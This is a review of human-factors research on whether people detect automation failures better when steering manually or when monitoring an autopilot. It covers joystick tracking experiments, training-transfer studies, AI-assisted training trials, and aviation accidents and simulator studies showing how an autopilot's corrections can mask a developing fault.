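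To test the idea, they aligned the recordings at the start of each failure and averaged them. When the autopilot was steering, the error grew after a failure, and it grew more in the failures that students caught than in those they missed. When the students were steering, the error grew less, and by about the same amount whether or not they caught the failure. But they moved the joystick faster before they reported a failure, as controlling the failed system required. The students had begun to adapt, and they could have sensed this through their muscles and joints.

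They also looked for the measurements that best predicted how soon students reported a failure. For monitors, the best predictor was the size of the error 0.6 seconds after the failure, and larger errors went with quicker reports. For controllers, the best predictor was the error at 1.2 seconds, which explained about 10 percent of the variation in their response times. Adding the speed of the joystick at 0.6 seconds raised that to about 22 percent. Even with a third measurement, about 73 percent of the variation in each role remained unexplained.

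The clearest evidence comes from the timing of the reports. Controllers' reports accumulated quickly until about 1 to 1.3 seconds after a failure and then much more slowly, while monitors' reports accumulated at a more even pace. Wickens and Kessel inferred that controllers draw on the feel of their own changed movements for a second or two, until they perhaps forget how the joystick used to feel. After that, they have only the error on the screen, which their own adjustments have made smaller. Monitors lack this early evidence from movement, but the evidence on their screen stays strong.

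This account is worth taking seriously because it explains both the controllers' speed and their misses. It also predicts that controllers will have an advantage only when a failure forces them to steer differently. Wickens and Kessel used this prediction to explain Ephrath's result, since his failures were gradual drifts that people could correct without changing how they steered.

*The Structure of Processing Resource Demands in Monitoring Automatic Systems* reports a more general rule that Curry and Ephrath proposed in 1976. They expected monitors to notice failures sooner than controllers when steering takes up a lot of attention, when controllers adapt slowly, or when random disturbances hide the difference between what a controller expects from an input and what the system does. The last condition matters because knowing their own inputs helps controllers only if they can tell the effects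 of those inputs from the disturbances.

In either role, detection also depends on how conspicuous the failure is. Gawron cites Miller's 1965 finding that people quickly noticed when a system began to overreact to their inputs or reversed its response to them. Miller thought this was because ignoring such a change soon leads to large errors. The failure in the Illinois experiments was subtler, and the students could correct for part of it without realising.

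### The joystick test

The recordings show that the students moved differently after a failure, but not that they felt the difference and used it. They also knew what movements they had intended to make, and could have used that knowledge to recognize that something had changed, even without any sensation from the hand.

Gawron describes a 1978 experiment that tested whether controllers notice failures through what they feel in the joystick. Participants did the tracking task with a joystick that either resisted their hand with a force of 520 grams or moved freely. Those with the free-moving joystick noticed as many failures, and noticed them as quickly, which suggests that controllers don't rely on the joystick's resistance.

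This result counts against the idea that controllers detect failures by feeling how hard they have to push. It is weaker evidence against the broader proprioceptive explanation, because people using a free-moving joystick can still sense their hand's position and speed, and the earlier analysis had singled out joystick speed, not force. A more telling test would have the autopilot move a joystick under the monitor's hand, so that the monitor could feel its corrections without making them. If monitors then detected failures as quickly as controllers, the feel of the movement would be enough to explain the controllers' advantage. If they didn't, the advantage would more likely come from controllers knowing what they meant to do.

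### Steering and arithmetic interfere with different roles

In 1980 the Illinois researchers tested whether controllers and monitors notice failures through different channels. They reasoned that if so, different kinds of extra work should distract them. Gawron reports that they gave participants either a second tracking task or mental arithmetic. The second tracking task made controllers worse at detecting failures but did not affect monitors. Mental arithmetic did affect monitors. Controllers detected failures faster overall, and this time more accurately too.

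The researchers concluded that monitors depend on perception and thought, which arithmetic also uses, while controllers depend on the mental resources that guide movement. In their view, automating the steering does not necessarily reduce a person's workload but "merely shifts the locus of processing demands".

The finding about controllers fits the proprioceptive explanation, but it would also fit a simpler one. A second tracking task makes people steer the main one less well, so their cursor wanders more even when nothing is wrong, and a failure becomes harder to detect. The result for monitors also differs from the 1977 report, in which a tracking side task made monitors worse as well. Wickens and Kessel then blamed the extra display that everyone had to watch. A side task's effect on monitoring may therefore depend as much on where people have to look as on what they have to do with their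 hands.

Micalizzi and Wickens (1980), in *The Application of Additive Factors Methodology to Workload Assessment*, checked the claim about monitors in another way. Their participants watched an autopilot for failures while judging, as quickly as they could, whether a character belonged to a set they had memorised. The researchers could make the judgement task harder by masking the character or requiring a more complicated response.

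Suppose the mask slows people by 50 milliseconds when they have nothing else to do. If it also slows them by 50 milliseconds while they monitor the autopilot, monitoring probably doesn't use the resources people need to see through the mask. If it slows them by 80 milliseconds, the two tasks are competing for those resources. Micalizzi and Wickens found this extra slowing with the mask but not with the complicated response. Monitoring an autopilot takes up perception and leaves people's ability to select and make responses largely free. They did not test people who were steering, so their experiment supports only the part of the 1980 conclusion about monitoring.

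If they are right, a pilot monitoring an autopilot can operate a switch and still detect failures almost as well, but reading a chart will interfere with detection. Handing the steering back to the pilot is not always possible, either. Micalizzi and Wickens point out that some systems respond so slowly or are so unstable that a person cannot control them steadily without automation, however good that person is at noticing its failures.

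## The transfer experiment: practice at controlling improved later monitoring

All five students in the 1977 experiment both steered and monitored, so anything they learned at the joystick could help them when they watched the autopilot. To find out how much it helped, Kessel and Wickens repeated the experiment with separate groups, two of which changed roles halfway through. This let them test the training effect directly by comparing monitors who had already controlled the system with monitors who never had. They reported the results in a 1978 conference paper and then in a journal article, *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems* (1982).

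### Three groups over six days

The participants were male students, who could earn more by detecting failures well. The tracking task, the side task and the failure were the same as before. Only the order of the roles differed between groups:

| Group | Days 1–3 | Days 4–6 |
|---|---|---|
| Control-first | Control | Monitor |
| Monitor-first | Monitor | Control |
| Monitor-only | Monitor | Monitor |

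Each three-day block began with a training day, when the students steered or watched the system in both its normal and its failed state and then practised detecting the change. On each of the next two days they did 15 trials like those of 1977, with about five failures per trial. The researchers told them after every trial how well they had done. Over the block, each student faced about 150 scored failures, either as a controller or as a monitor.

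The conference paper's method section and the 1982 article both give 18 participants, but the conference paper's abstract gives 16. The statistics fit 18. Tests comparing two groups have 10 degrees of freedom, which is the number of people minus the number of groups, so two groups contained 12 people and all three contained 18.

### Speed and accuracy in one score

Kessel and Wickens compared the groups on their combined score, which is ten times the ROC area, minus the latency in seconds. A guesser has an ROC area of 0.5, so one who takes five seconds scores 5 − 5 = 0. Someone who detects every failure instantly, with no false alarms, scores 10.

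Suppose a careful student has an area of 0.95 and takes 3.4 seconds, while a quick student has an area of 0.92 and takes 2.7 seconds. The careful student scores 9.5 − 3.4 = 6.1 and the quick student scores 9.2 − 2.7 = 6.5. The quick student scores higher because being 0.7 seconds faster adds 0.7 points, while the careful student's extra accuracy adds only 0.3.

The controllers showed no such trade-off in the first three days, when they were both faster and more accurate than the monitors. The difference in the groups' combined scores gave an F value of 18.4. F compares the difference between groups with the variation within each group. With two groups of six, it must exceed 4.96 to pass the usual test, which allows a 5 percent risk of mistaking chance for a real difference.

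The controllers' lead in the combined score was about five times as large as in 1977, but this does not mean they had become nearly five times as fast or as accurate. In 1977, their lower accuracy had cancelled out part of their speed advantage, whereas in the new experiment both speed and accuracy favoured them.

Kessel and Wickens had predicted a wider gap because the new monitors had never steered, which implies that they should have done worse than the 1977 monitors. Instead they did about as well, and the controllers did better. The evidence for the controllers' improvement is modest (t = 2.18 with 9 degrees of freedom) and is significant at the 5 percent level only in a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in one direction.

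The researchers thought that learning both roles had held back the 1977 controllers. While monitoring, those students learned to rely on the screen, and they kept doing so while steering, when the feel of their own movements would have been more useful. The new controllers had not formed this habit.

But the 1977 monitors, who had practised steering, performed almost identically to the new monitors, who had not. If practice at steering makes people better monitors, the 1977 monitors should have done better. The case for a training effect therefore depends on the students who changed roles. The comparison doesn't refute the effect, though, because the two experiments tested different people and the earlier students never spent three days on one role.

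### What carried over

The control-first group began monitoring on day 4. On trials without a side task, it monitored better than a group of beginners had in their first three days. The F value was 5.19, just above the 4.96 needed for statistical significance.

By then the former controllers had spent three more days in the laboratory than the beginners, so they might simply have been more familiar with the equipment and the procedure. Kessel and Wickens replied that the monitor-only group had spent just as long there and did no better in its second three days than in its first. If familiarity were enough, that group should have improved too.

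This answer is reasonable but incomplete. The former controllers beat the beginners and the monitor-only group failed to improve, but these results don't establish that the former controllers were better than the monitor-only group. One group's result can be statistically significant and another's not, even when the real difference between the groups is small. Comparing the former controllers directly with the monitor-only group on the last two days would be a stronger test.

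Boredom might also have hidden a benefit that the monitor-only group gained from familiarity, since they did the same job for six days while the former controllers had just started a new one. A fourth group could have steered an unrelated system for three days before monitoring this one. Its members would have had as much variety and laboratory time as the former controllers, but no practice with the system they later monitored.

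In the other direction, prior monitoring helped people detect failures while controlling, but only briefly. On their first day of testing, the former monitors did much better than novice controllers who had not monitored first. The advantage seemed to have disappeared by the second day, and it was not statistically reliable over both days combined. Kessel and Wickens concluded in 1978 that monitoring gives a small, temporary head start, but in their 1982 abstract they reported no transfer from monitoring to controlling.

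The later wording is too strong for groups of this size. If monitoring raised later performance as a controller by half a standard deviation, a useful gain, a standard test on two groups of six would detect it only about one time in eight. The experiment could rule out only a very large lasting benefit.

The experiment also helps to separate the effect of training from the effect of being in control at the time. In the last three days, the monitors and controllers swapped roles, and the people now in control still detected failures better (F = 6.76), though by somewhat less than in the first three days. Practice at controlling had improved the new monitors' detection, but not enough to make up for no longer having the joystick.

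### One internal model or two

Kessel and Wickens inferred from the uneven transfer that controllers and monitors develop relatively independent internal models. If both roles taught people the same thing, monitoring should prepare them for controlling as well as controlling prepares them for monitoring. A monitor learns how the cursor usually moves. A controller also learns how it responds to their own hand, which nobody can practise by watching. Kessel and Wickens therefore warned against using performance in one role to predict performance in the other.

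If the models were completely independent, though, practice would not transfer in either direction. The results fit better with a controller's model that includes much of what a monitor needs, as well as knowledge of hand movements that a monitor can't use.

The 1982 article also reports that monitors who had controlled the system relied on different perceptual cues from those who had not. Steering may have taught them what to look for on the screen. For example, someone who has struggled to stop a failed cursor knows that it tends to run past its target and may look for that when the autopilot steers, while someone who has only watched might wait until the overall error becomes large.

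If so, a trainer might get the same benefit by pointing out the telltale movement, with no joystick practice. Bainbridge thought that special training could teach monitors what correct behaviour looks like. Kessel and Wickens had no group that received such instruction, so they could not tell whether people need to learn these cues by steering or could learn them from instruction alone.

### How far the result reaches

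Every failure in the experiment was the same change in the joystick's effect. The controllers practised steering the system after that change, so they were learning to handle the fault they would later have to notice. An airline pilot who flies by hand for practice nearly always flies an aircraft that is working normally. The experiment therefore supports simulator sessions that include failures more than it supports routine hand-flying, and it doesn't show whether practice with one fault helps people notice a different one.

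The failures also occurred roughly every half minute, and the students expected them. When failures are rare, practice might matter more, because a monitor who knows what normal behaviour looks like needs fewer reminders, or it might matter less, because even a skilled monitor will miss a failure after they have stopped looking.

The test took place within three days of the practice, so it doesn't show how long the benefit lasts or how often people would need to renew it, such as by briefly returning to manual control, which other researchers tried later. The test measured only whether people detected failures, not whether they could diagnose or recover from them.

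This result gives Bainbridge's argument useful but limited support. She worried that operators who had never run a plant by hand would monitor it worse than their predecessors had, and the students who had never steered did monitor worse. But the sample was small and the statistical margin was narrow.

### Taking an active part without steering

People who monitor a system without controlling it can still be more or less active. In *Active Participation in Highly Automated Systems*, Idaszak and Hulin (1989) tested whether monitors do better when their instructions encourage them to look for trouble instead of waiting for an alarm.

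The 112 male students worked in pairs during a single two-hour session. Each student watched about a dozen linked components on a computer screen and used the arrow keys to correct any value that strayed. If a component reached a limit and the student did nothing, an alarm appeared on it. A film played throughout the monitoring task to give bored students something else to watch.

The researchers told the active group to learn how the components affected one another and to correct them before an alarm appeared. They told the passive group that the computer would raise an alarm when necessary, so there was no need to watch the screen all the time.

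The active students noticed limits after an average of 6.7 seconds and the passive students after 8.8 seconds. For alarms the times were 3.1 and 4.8 seconds. The passive students were allowed to look away from the system, and their scores on a quiz about the film suggest that they were slower because they spent much more time watching it. They scored 24.6 points, compared with 11.9 for the active students.

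Both groups could adjust the components by hand, so neither was purely monitoring, and they differed only in their instructions. The experiment therefore shows how a person's understanding of the job affects attention, but it does not test what practice at controlling adds. It is still relevant to automation, because an operator who trusts the alarms has much the same reason to look away as the passive students had.

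To see whether active participation helped students learn the system, Idaszak and Hulin also had them draw their part of it from memory after the first 20 minutes. The active students remembered about one more component value than the passive students, but the difference narrowly missed significance at the 5 percent level. Idaszak and Hulin suspected that a drawing was a poor measure of the knowledge people use to control a system.

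In a later trial, some components stopped responding to the arrow keys, and the students had to work out which one had caused the problem. The active students proposed more plausible causes only if the researchers had encouraged them to talk to their partners during the diagnosis. Talking seemed to make the passive students' answers less plausible. This pattern was also not significant at the 5 percent level (p = .08). The active students who talked were also the slowest to answer, so some of their advantage may have come from taking more time.

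Being active clearly helped people notice changes while they were watching. The report's abstract states that active participation also improved diagnosis, but in the results any benefit for diagnosing a fault afterwards was small and depended on other conditions. Idaszak and Hulin acknowledged that their students worked on the monitoring task for only an hour, on an artificial system that gave them little chance to build the knowledge real operators have.

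The passive students reported a larger increase in effort and difficulty than the active students when they moved from monitoring to diagnosis. This fits Bainbridge's view that a quiet job prepares people badly for an emergency, although these reports measure how the work felt, not how well the students did it.

### Tools that leave some of the work to the operator

The design of a diagnostic tool can also determine how active its user is. Kerstholt and Passenier (2000), in *Fault management in supervisory control*, asked 30 maritime students to diagnose disturbances in a simulated ship-control task with one of two tools. The interactive tool gave advice only after students entered the symptom values, while the automatic tool gave them the correct action immediately.

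Both tools gave the same advice, but the students with the automatic tool took more incorrect actions. Entering the symptoms may have made the other students pay attention to what was wrong before they acted.

Kerstholt and Passenier then took the tools away. The two groups performed equally well, but the students who had used the interactive tool approached problems in a more structured way. This could matter when one fault spreads to other parts of a system. In an earlier experiment with 39 students, the researchers had found that people tended to deal with disturbances one after another, a kind of tunnel vision that made them worse at handling faults that spread.

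People who had used the interactive tool kept a better method when working without it, but their results did not measurably improve. The method might improve results with harder faults or after longer use, but the experiment gives no evidence that it does. On these results, a designer who cares only about how well people cope without the tool has no reason to choose the interactive version. The stronger reason to choose it is that people made fewer mistakes while using it.

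### Do skilled people make better monitors?

Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2024), in *Operator selection for human-automation teaming*, measured the skill people already had instead of giving them practice. Participants first judged whether pairs of aircraft were in conflict by comparing when each would reach the point where their paths crossed. They then supervised automation that detected and resolved some or all of the conflicts in a simulated air traffic control task.

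When the automation failed, people with better manual skill intervened faster and more accurately. But much of the difference between people remained unexplained, and the researchers suggested that other mental skills also matter.

This result shows that manual skill and good supervision go together in a modern task that involves judgement rather than joystick control, but not that one produces the other. Someone with quick eyes and good concentration might do well at both without practising either. Kessel and Wickens partly avoided this problem by deciding who practised what, although with six people per group, one group could still have been more able by chance.

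Experiments with professional pilots have a different limitation. *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight* (Van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues, 2025) compared how quickly 20 pilots noticed faults when flying by hand and when using an autopilot. All of them held professional licences and had therefore learned to fly manually, so the experiment measures the momentary effect of flying by hand rather than using an autopilot. It cannot show how people who had never flown would monitor.

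Research on movement is a partial substitute because it can separate seeing an action from performing it. *Unconscious Effects of Action on Perception*, a review, describes a brain-imaging study of expert dancers who watched moves that men or women typically perform. The dancers had seen both kinds equally often but had performed only those typical of their own gender. Brain areas involved in both performing and observing actions were more active when the dancers watched the moves they had performed. The review also reports that active basketball players predicted more quickly and accurately whether a free shot would succeed.

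The basketball result is closer to monitoring because the players made judgements that could be right or wrong. More brain activity in the dancers doesn't mean they would have been better at noticing a mistake. *Unravelling the contributions of motor experience and conceptual knowledge in action perception* mentions stronger evidence from experiments in which people learned unfamiliar actions. Performing the actions changed how people perceived them in ways that watching alone did not.

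People can still learn a great deal by watching. In *Watch and Learn*, an experiment on movement tasks, people who had only observed a second task later performed it about as accurately as people who had practised it. Those who practised both tasks also forgot more of the first one. These results suggest that Kessel and Wickens's finding about prior monitoring depends on what people watch. An autopilot that steers after a fixed delay and never adapts is a poor model of how a person should steer.

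### Practice with AI and practice without it

The same question about practice arises when people learn to make judgements with help from AI. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) reports a randomised experiment in which people learned a cancer-diagnosis task with or without a predictive AI, and then did the task with or without the AI. The table gives the average accuracy of each group.

| | Later work without AI | Later work with AI |
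|---|---|---|
| Trained without AI | 67.8% | 75.5% |
| Trained with AI | 71.0% | 81.3% |

People who trained with the AI did 3.2 percentage points better without it than people who trained alone, which is evidence against the idea that any help during practice weakens the skill. The group that trained with the AI also gained more from having it later, 10.3 points compared with 7.7, so the training may have taught them to use the tool as well as to diagnose.

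This experiment, though, measured how accurately people learning to diagnose cases made their diagnoses, whereas Kessel and Wickens measured whether people noticed that the automation had failed. It therefore does not show whether people who trained with the AI would be better or worse at catching its mistakes. Those who trained with AI and worked alone raised fewer false alarms but may have missed more cancers, though the increase in misses was small enough to be due to chance.

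*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) proposes a closer modern counterpart to the 1978 experiment. Its participants practise checking whether claims are true in one of three ways. One group sees the AI's verdict and explanation before making a judgement. Another sees the evidence and must commit to a judgement before the AI reveals its verdict, much as Kerstholt and Passenier's interactive tool asked for symptoms before giving advice. A third checks comparable claims without AI. All three groups then evaluate new claims without AI.

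The unaided group matters because practice with AI could be better than no practice and still worse than the unaided practice it replaces. If researchers compared the AI group only with an idle group, they would mistake an advantage over no practice for proof that the AI trains people well. The protocol also measures success by the later test, since an interface can make people feel more involved without improving what they can do alone.

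## Simulated flight: when the autopilot helps detection and when it hides the failure

Ephrath and Curry (1977), in *Detection by pilots of system failures during instrument landings*, reported that professional pilots landing a simulated airliner noticed a failure sooner when the autopilot was flying the part of the landing that went wrong than when they were flying that part themselves. Young and the Illinois researchers found the opposite with a joystick.

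In *Investigation of Pilot's Role and Display Requirements in Automatic Landings*, a progress report to NASA for 1973–74, Curry noted that Young had found monitors worse than controllers at detecting failures, while Vreuls and colleagues had found them better in 1968. In fog so thick that the autopilot has to land the aircraft, the pilot's job is to notice if the automatic system fails, identify the failure and take over. An airline therefore needs to know whether pilots do this better when they fly part of the approach themselves.

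### Landing without seeing the runway

Ephrath and Curry tested 15 professional pilots in a cockpit simulator. Curry's group had modeled the simulated aircraft on flight data from the DC-8, a large jet airliner. The pilots could not see the runway, so they relied on two radio beams. The localizer marks the line to the runway, and the glide slope marks the angle of descent.

The autopilot could follow both beams, one of them or neither, so the pilot monitored the whole approach, steered while the autopilot managed the descent, managed the descent while the autopilot steered, or flew everything by hand. The researchers combined these four arrangements with three levels of wind and three failure conditions (a steering failure, a descent failure or no failure), giving 36 combinations.

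The experimenters also measured workload. In Curry's plan for the experiment, two small red lights sat at the edge of the pilot's vision. Every few seconds one came on, and the pilot had two seconds to turn it off with a thumb switch on the control wheel. Pilots would respond more slowly or miss more lights when flying left them less attention to spare.

The failures were slow drifts. *Pilot Detection of Masked Hazards and Failures in Manual and Automated Flight* (van den Eijkel, 2023), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, describes them in a review of earlier experiments. A steering failure took the aircraft about 1.25 degrees off the localizer after 100 seconds, and a descent failure took it 0.35 degrees off the glide slope after 30 seconds. Five nautical miles from the localizer's transmitter, 1.25 degrees is about 200 metres to one side.

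Workload was lowest when the pilots only monitored and highest when they controlled the aircraft. (Gawron's review reports the opposite, but Ephrath and Curry's own abstract is clear.) Pilots detected a failure in the steering or the descent significantly faster when the autopilot was flying that axis. Gawron also reports that they missed failures only on an axis they were flying by hand.

Stronger winds raised the pilots' workload and slowed their detection. Pilots also took longer to notice steering failures than descent failures, but this may only reflect how the instruments work. On a typical landing display, the steering (localizer) needle reaches the edge at about 2.5 degrees and the descent (glide slope) needle at about 0.7 degrees. If the simulator used that scale, the steering failure took more than three times as long as the descent failure to move its needle halfway to the edge.

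### Why flying by hand did not help

Workload explains part of the result, because a pilot who is fighting gusts has less time to check whether the instruments agree. But detection time did not rise steadily with workload, and Ephrath and Curry concluded that the pilot's role had a separate effect. The arrangements in which the pilot flew one axis and monitored the other help to show this, since the pilot's workload was roughly the same whichever axis failed.

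The kind of failure better explains the rest. At Illinois, the failure changed how the cursor responded to the joystick, so the students' movements stopped having their usual effect. In the landing simulator, the aircraft responded normally but the guidance was wrong. Pilots who flew by hand followed a flight director, a symbol on the main display that shows how to pitch and bank the aircraft to stay on course. When an axis failed, the flight director steered them away from the beam.

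Pilots could therefore follow the symbol perfectly and still drift off course. A good internal model of the aircraft could not reveal the failure, because the aircraft responded as it always did. The evidence was in the localizer and glide-slope readings, which pilots concentrating on the flight director were less likely to check. This is consistent with Wickens and Kessel's explanation that the gradual drifts did not force anyone to steer differently.

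Ephrath and Young (1981), in *Monitoring vs. Man-in-the-Loop Detection of Aircraft Control Failures*, compare the landing results with tracking experiments in which controllers did better than monitors. In one experiment, the same people steered throughout some runs and only watched during others. In a third type of run, they began by steering, but two seconds before the failure the researchers replaced their display with a recording, so their movements no longer had any effect.

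According to van den Eijkel, people who were actually steering reported the failure within one second on about 70 percent of runs. When they were only watching, or when their joystick had no effect, they took three to five seconds to reach the same percentage. In Young's 1969 experiment, disconnecting the joystick slowed people only slightly, which suggested that recent practice, rather than being in control, made them faster. In van den Eijkel's experiment, everyone had the same practice, but they were slower once the joystick had no effect. This is better evidence that being in control helps at that moment, although the sudden switch to a recording may also have confused people.

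### When controlling should help

Gawron quotes two researchers who proposed rules that fit both sets of results. Thomas Sheridan suggested in 1976 that people should control a system when the visible error is not enough to reveal a failure, or when the feel of their own inputs helps them adapt quickly. He thought they should monitor and let the machine control if controlling demands so much attention that they can't look at other displays with important signs of failure.

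William Rouse argued in 1981 that controlling a system helps people detect failures only if it gives them cues that directly aid detection and their workload is low enough for them to use those cues. Otherwise, controlling only takes attention away from detection.

Both conditions held in the basic tracking experiments, where the failure changed the feel of the task and people had little else to do, but neither held in the landing simulator. This makes Rouse's rule plausible, as Gawron says, but the landing experiment cannot show which condition mattered more because both were missing. Rouse was also explaining results he already knew, so their agreement with his rule is not an independent test of it.

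A later experiment casts doubt on Wickens and Kessel's idea that steering helps detection by keeping people's eyes on the display. Kaderka (2014), in *Experiments and a model of pilot system failure detection*, tracked the eyes of 12 pilots in a simulated lunar landing. When the pilots took over from the autopilot, they looked more at the instruments they needed for steering but did not notice signs of failure on those instruments any sooner. Apparently, using an instrument to steer is different from checking whether its reading makes sense.

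Before reporting a failure, Kaderka's pilots also looked for longer at the part of the display where signs of it appeared. He inferred that pilots detect a failure in two steps, first noticing a conflict between what they expected and what they see, then watching the instrument to confirm it. In a separate experiment, 14 pilots had a higher workload and lower situation awareness with each additional axis they flew by hand. How quickly they detected a failure depended on the kind of failure and the number of axes they were flying.

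### How a working autopilot hides a fault

In the landing experiment, the guidance failed and the aircraft visibly left its course. But when the autopilot works properly and something else fails, the autopilot corrects for the fault and so removes the sign of it that a pilot would normally see. Researchers and regulators call this masking.

Suppose a fault pushes the aircraft to the right, and the push grows by one unit every second. The autopilot can push back to the left with up to 60 units. For the first minute the wings stay level, and the only sign of trouble is that the controls move steadily to the left. A pilot flying by hand would have to add one unit of left control every second and might wonder why. If the pilot disconnects the autopilot after 50 seconds, its correction disappears, and the pilot faces a push of 50 units without having felt it build.

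An autopilot can hide a growing fault by correcting for it. Bainbridge had this problem in mind when she asked for automation to fail obviously. In 1990 the psychologist Donald Norman illustrated it by imagining a human pilot who steers against such a fault and remarks aloud that the aircraft needs more and more correction. An autopilot that only holds the wings level gives the crew no such warning.

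An experiment by Curry's group suggests how much a partial correction could delay detection. People watched a line that moved randomly up and down on a screen, and they had to report when its average position shifted. When they had unlimited time, the size of the shift multiplied by the average time they took to report it was roughly constant. This is what would happen if people added up the deviations they saw until the total reached a threshold:

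detection time = threshold / size of the deviation

With a threshold of 12 units, a deviation of 3 units per second takes 4 seconds to detect, and a deviation of 1 unit per second takes 12 seconds. If the same rule held in a cockpit, a deviation would take ten times as long to notice when the autopilot cancelled 90 percent of it, and none would accumulate toward the threshold when the autopilot cancelled all of it.

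When people had limited time to respond and knew that a shift would always occur, they reported small shifts much sooner than the rule predicted. Pilots on an ordinary flight don't know that a fault is coming, so they are more like the people who had unlimited time.

In simulated approaches, pilots also struggled to detect autopilot failures that produced little visible change. Gawron reports that Vreuls and colleagues either made the autopilot stop controlling the aircraft, which left no immediate sign, or made it drift at a quarter of a degree per second. Pilots missed 39 of 216 stops (18 percent) and 5 of 216 drifts (2 percent). Without a caution light, they took an average of 15.7 seconds to detect a stop and 7.2 seconds to detect a drift. Some pilots who noticed a failure then blamed the wrong axis or disconnected the wrong part of the autopilot.

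Pilots may also choose to wait. In a study by Beringer and Harris that van den Eijkel describes, pilots flew a simulated light aircraft on autopilot while a fault slowly pitched it up or down. Those who immediately disconnected the autopilot responded after an average of 17.7 seconds, while those who overrode it by hand took 46.2 seconds. Three pilots never diagnosed the fault. Seven pilots said they preferred to fly through mild failures and disconnect only for severe ones, which is dangerous if a fault seems mild only because the autopilot is still compensating for it.

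In its guidance, the US Federal Aviation Administration tells designers to consider how an autopilot might mask a hazard, and advises pilots of smaller aircraft to consider not using the autopilot when they can see ice on the aircraft. Ice changes how the controls feel, and a pilot whose hands are off the controls cannot feel the change. Van den Eijkel objects that the guidance does not explain which changes pilots should expect to feel, or how they should watch for trouble if they leave the autopilot on.

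He cites the fatal 1994 crash of American Eagle Flight 4184, an ATR 72 propeller airliner that met severe icing while on autopilot. The autopilot disconnected, the aircraft rolled abruptly to the right, and the pilots could not recover.

### China Airlines Flight 006

On 19 February 1985, a Boeing 747 with 274 people on board was flying from Taipei to Los Angeles on autopilot at 41,000 feet. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), the automatic throttles moved forward to regain speed, and three engines responded but the No. 4 engine, the outermost on the right wing, did not.

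The crew easily detected the engine failure because the flight engineer saw it on his gauges, but the captain said he did not "feel" anything unusual. With less thrust on the right, the aircraft tended to turn and roll that way. A pilot would normally counter this with the rudder. The 747's autopilot could not use the rudder to steer, so it used the ailerons and spoilers, movable surfaces on the wings, to keep the wings nearly level.

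The crew concentrated on the engine and the falling airspeed. They tried to restart the engine at 41,000 feet, although the maximum altitude for a restart was 30,000 feet. As the speed fell below 240 knots, the captain used the autopilot to lower the nose. The speed kept falling, so he disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose faster.

The autopilot's correction disappeared with it. The first officer looked up, saw a slight right bank and told the captain. While the captain was trying to correct the bank, the horizon line on his attitude display swung to vertical. The first officer thought both pilots' displays had failed, but the captain had seen that the first officer's display and the standby one matched his own. The aircraft fell into cloud, and the captain no longer knew which way up it was. He regained control after it came out of the cloud and he could see the horizon, and he levelled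 off at 9,500 feet. Two people were seriously injured, and the aircraft had major structural damage.

The NTSB attributed the accident to the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the flight instruments, and listed his over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. Van den Eijkel quotes the NTSB's finding that the autopilot "effectively masked the approaching onset of the loss of control of the airplane".

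He argues that a crew flying by hand would have had clearer signs of the problem. This is likely, because a pilot would have had to hold the wheel further and further to the left. But he is judging what would have happened in a single accident, and flying by hand would also have given the captain more to do while he dealt with the engine. The autopilot did not hide the bank completely either, since the first officer saw it as soon as he looked at the correct instrument.

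### Sriwijaya Air Flight 182

A pilot may see the autopilot's correction and misunderstand it. In January 2021 a Boeing 737 crashed into the sea a few minutes after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 62 people on board. AeroInside's *Sriwijaya B735 at Jakarta on Jan 9th 2021* reports the Indonesian investigators' finding that friction in the right thrust lever's mechanism made the lever stick, so the automatic throttle reduced power by pulling the left lever further back. The uneven thrust pushed the aircraft left while the autopilot was steering it right.

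The aircraft gradually rolled out of its right turn and into a left bank, and the crew did not notice. According to van den Eijkel, an alert about the bank angle surprised them. The autopilot had turned the control wheel far to the right to counter the uneven thrust. The crew thought this meant the aircraft was banking too far right, and the pilot steered left, which rolled it onto its back.

AIN's *SJ-182 Crash Highlights Throttle Failure and Crew Error* (2022) reports that maintenance logs showed 65 unresolved problems with the automatic throttle since 2013. The investigators also thought complacency about the automation might have led the pilots to monitor less actively.

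The wheel's position was a sign of the fault. But when an autopilot is correcting for a fault, the wheel shows which way the autopilot is pushing, and the aircraft may be going the other way. Pilots who had turned the wheel themselves would have known why it was in that position.

### An experiment on masking

These accidents cannot show how often masking delays detection, because nobody knows what the same crews would have done without an autopilot. Van den Eijkel tested this with 20 licensed airline pilots in his thesis experiment at Delft, which van den Eijkel and colleagues published in 2025. The pilots flew a Piper Seneca, a light aircraft with two propeller engines, in a motion simulator. Each pilot encountered two faults, once while flying by hand and once on autopilot.

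In one scenario, the left engine lost all its power over 60 seconds. The engine's pressure gauge gave a clear sign of this, falling to its lowest value within about 14 seconds. With the autopilot on, the control column slowly rolled to the right to keep the aircraft on its heading. If a pilot flying by hand did nothing, the aircraft banked 45 degrees to the left within 22 seconds.

In the other scenario, ice pushed the nose up and made the elevator, which controls pitch, less effective. No instrument showed this directly. With the autopilot on, the control column moved slowly forward to hold the nose down. After 92 seconds the column reached its limit, and the aircraft then began to stall, meaning that its wings stopped producing enough lift.

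To stop the pilots from concentrating on failures, the researchers told them that the study's purpose was to judge the simulator's realism. They asked the pilots to talk as if a co-pilot were present and to call out anything odd, and they timed detection from the recordings. Four other flights, two without a failure and two with a different fault, made the scenarios harder to predict. The researchers also varied the order so that learning from one flight to the next would affect both ways of flying.

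| Fault | Mode | Mean detection time | Median | Standard deviation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine failure | Autopilot | 20.40 s | 20.5 s | 9.19 s | 9–39 s |
| Engine failure | By hand | 20.75 s | 21 s | 7.62 s | 8–42 s |
| Icing | Autopilot | 77.70 s | 79.5 s | 15.00 s | 52–95 s |
| Icing | By hand | 69.80 s | 74 s | 15.10 s | 37–92 s |

Pilots noticed the engine failure almost equally fast with the autopilot and by hand (p = .888). They noticed the icing about eight seconds sooner by hand, but the difference was not significant at the 5 percent level (p = .058). The researchers called it marginally significant, a label they chose to use for any p-value below .06.

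The average probably understates the difference between autopilot and hand flying in the icing scenario. Everybody noticed once the aircraft began to stall, so a pilot who might otherwise have taken three minutes was recorded as taking about a minute and a half. With the autopilot on, eight of the 20 pilots noticed only when the stall began, compared with two when flying by hand.

The strength of that comparison depends on whether the two pilots who were late by hand were also late on autopilot. If they were, six pilots were late only on autopilot and none only by hand, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 3 percent of the time. If they were not, eight were late only on autopilot and two only by hand, which chance would produce about 11 percent of the time. The evidence points towards masking, but 20 pilots are too few to establish it.

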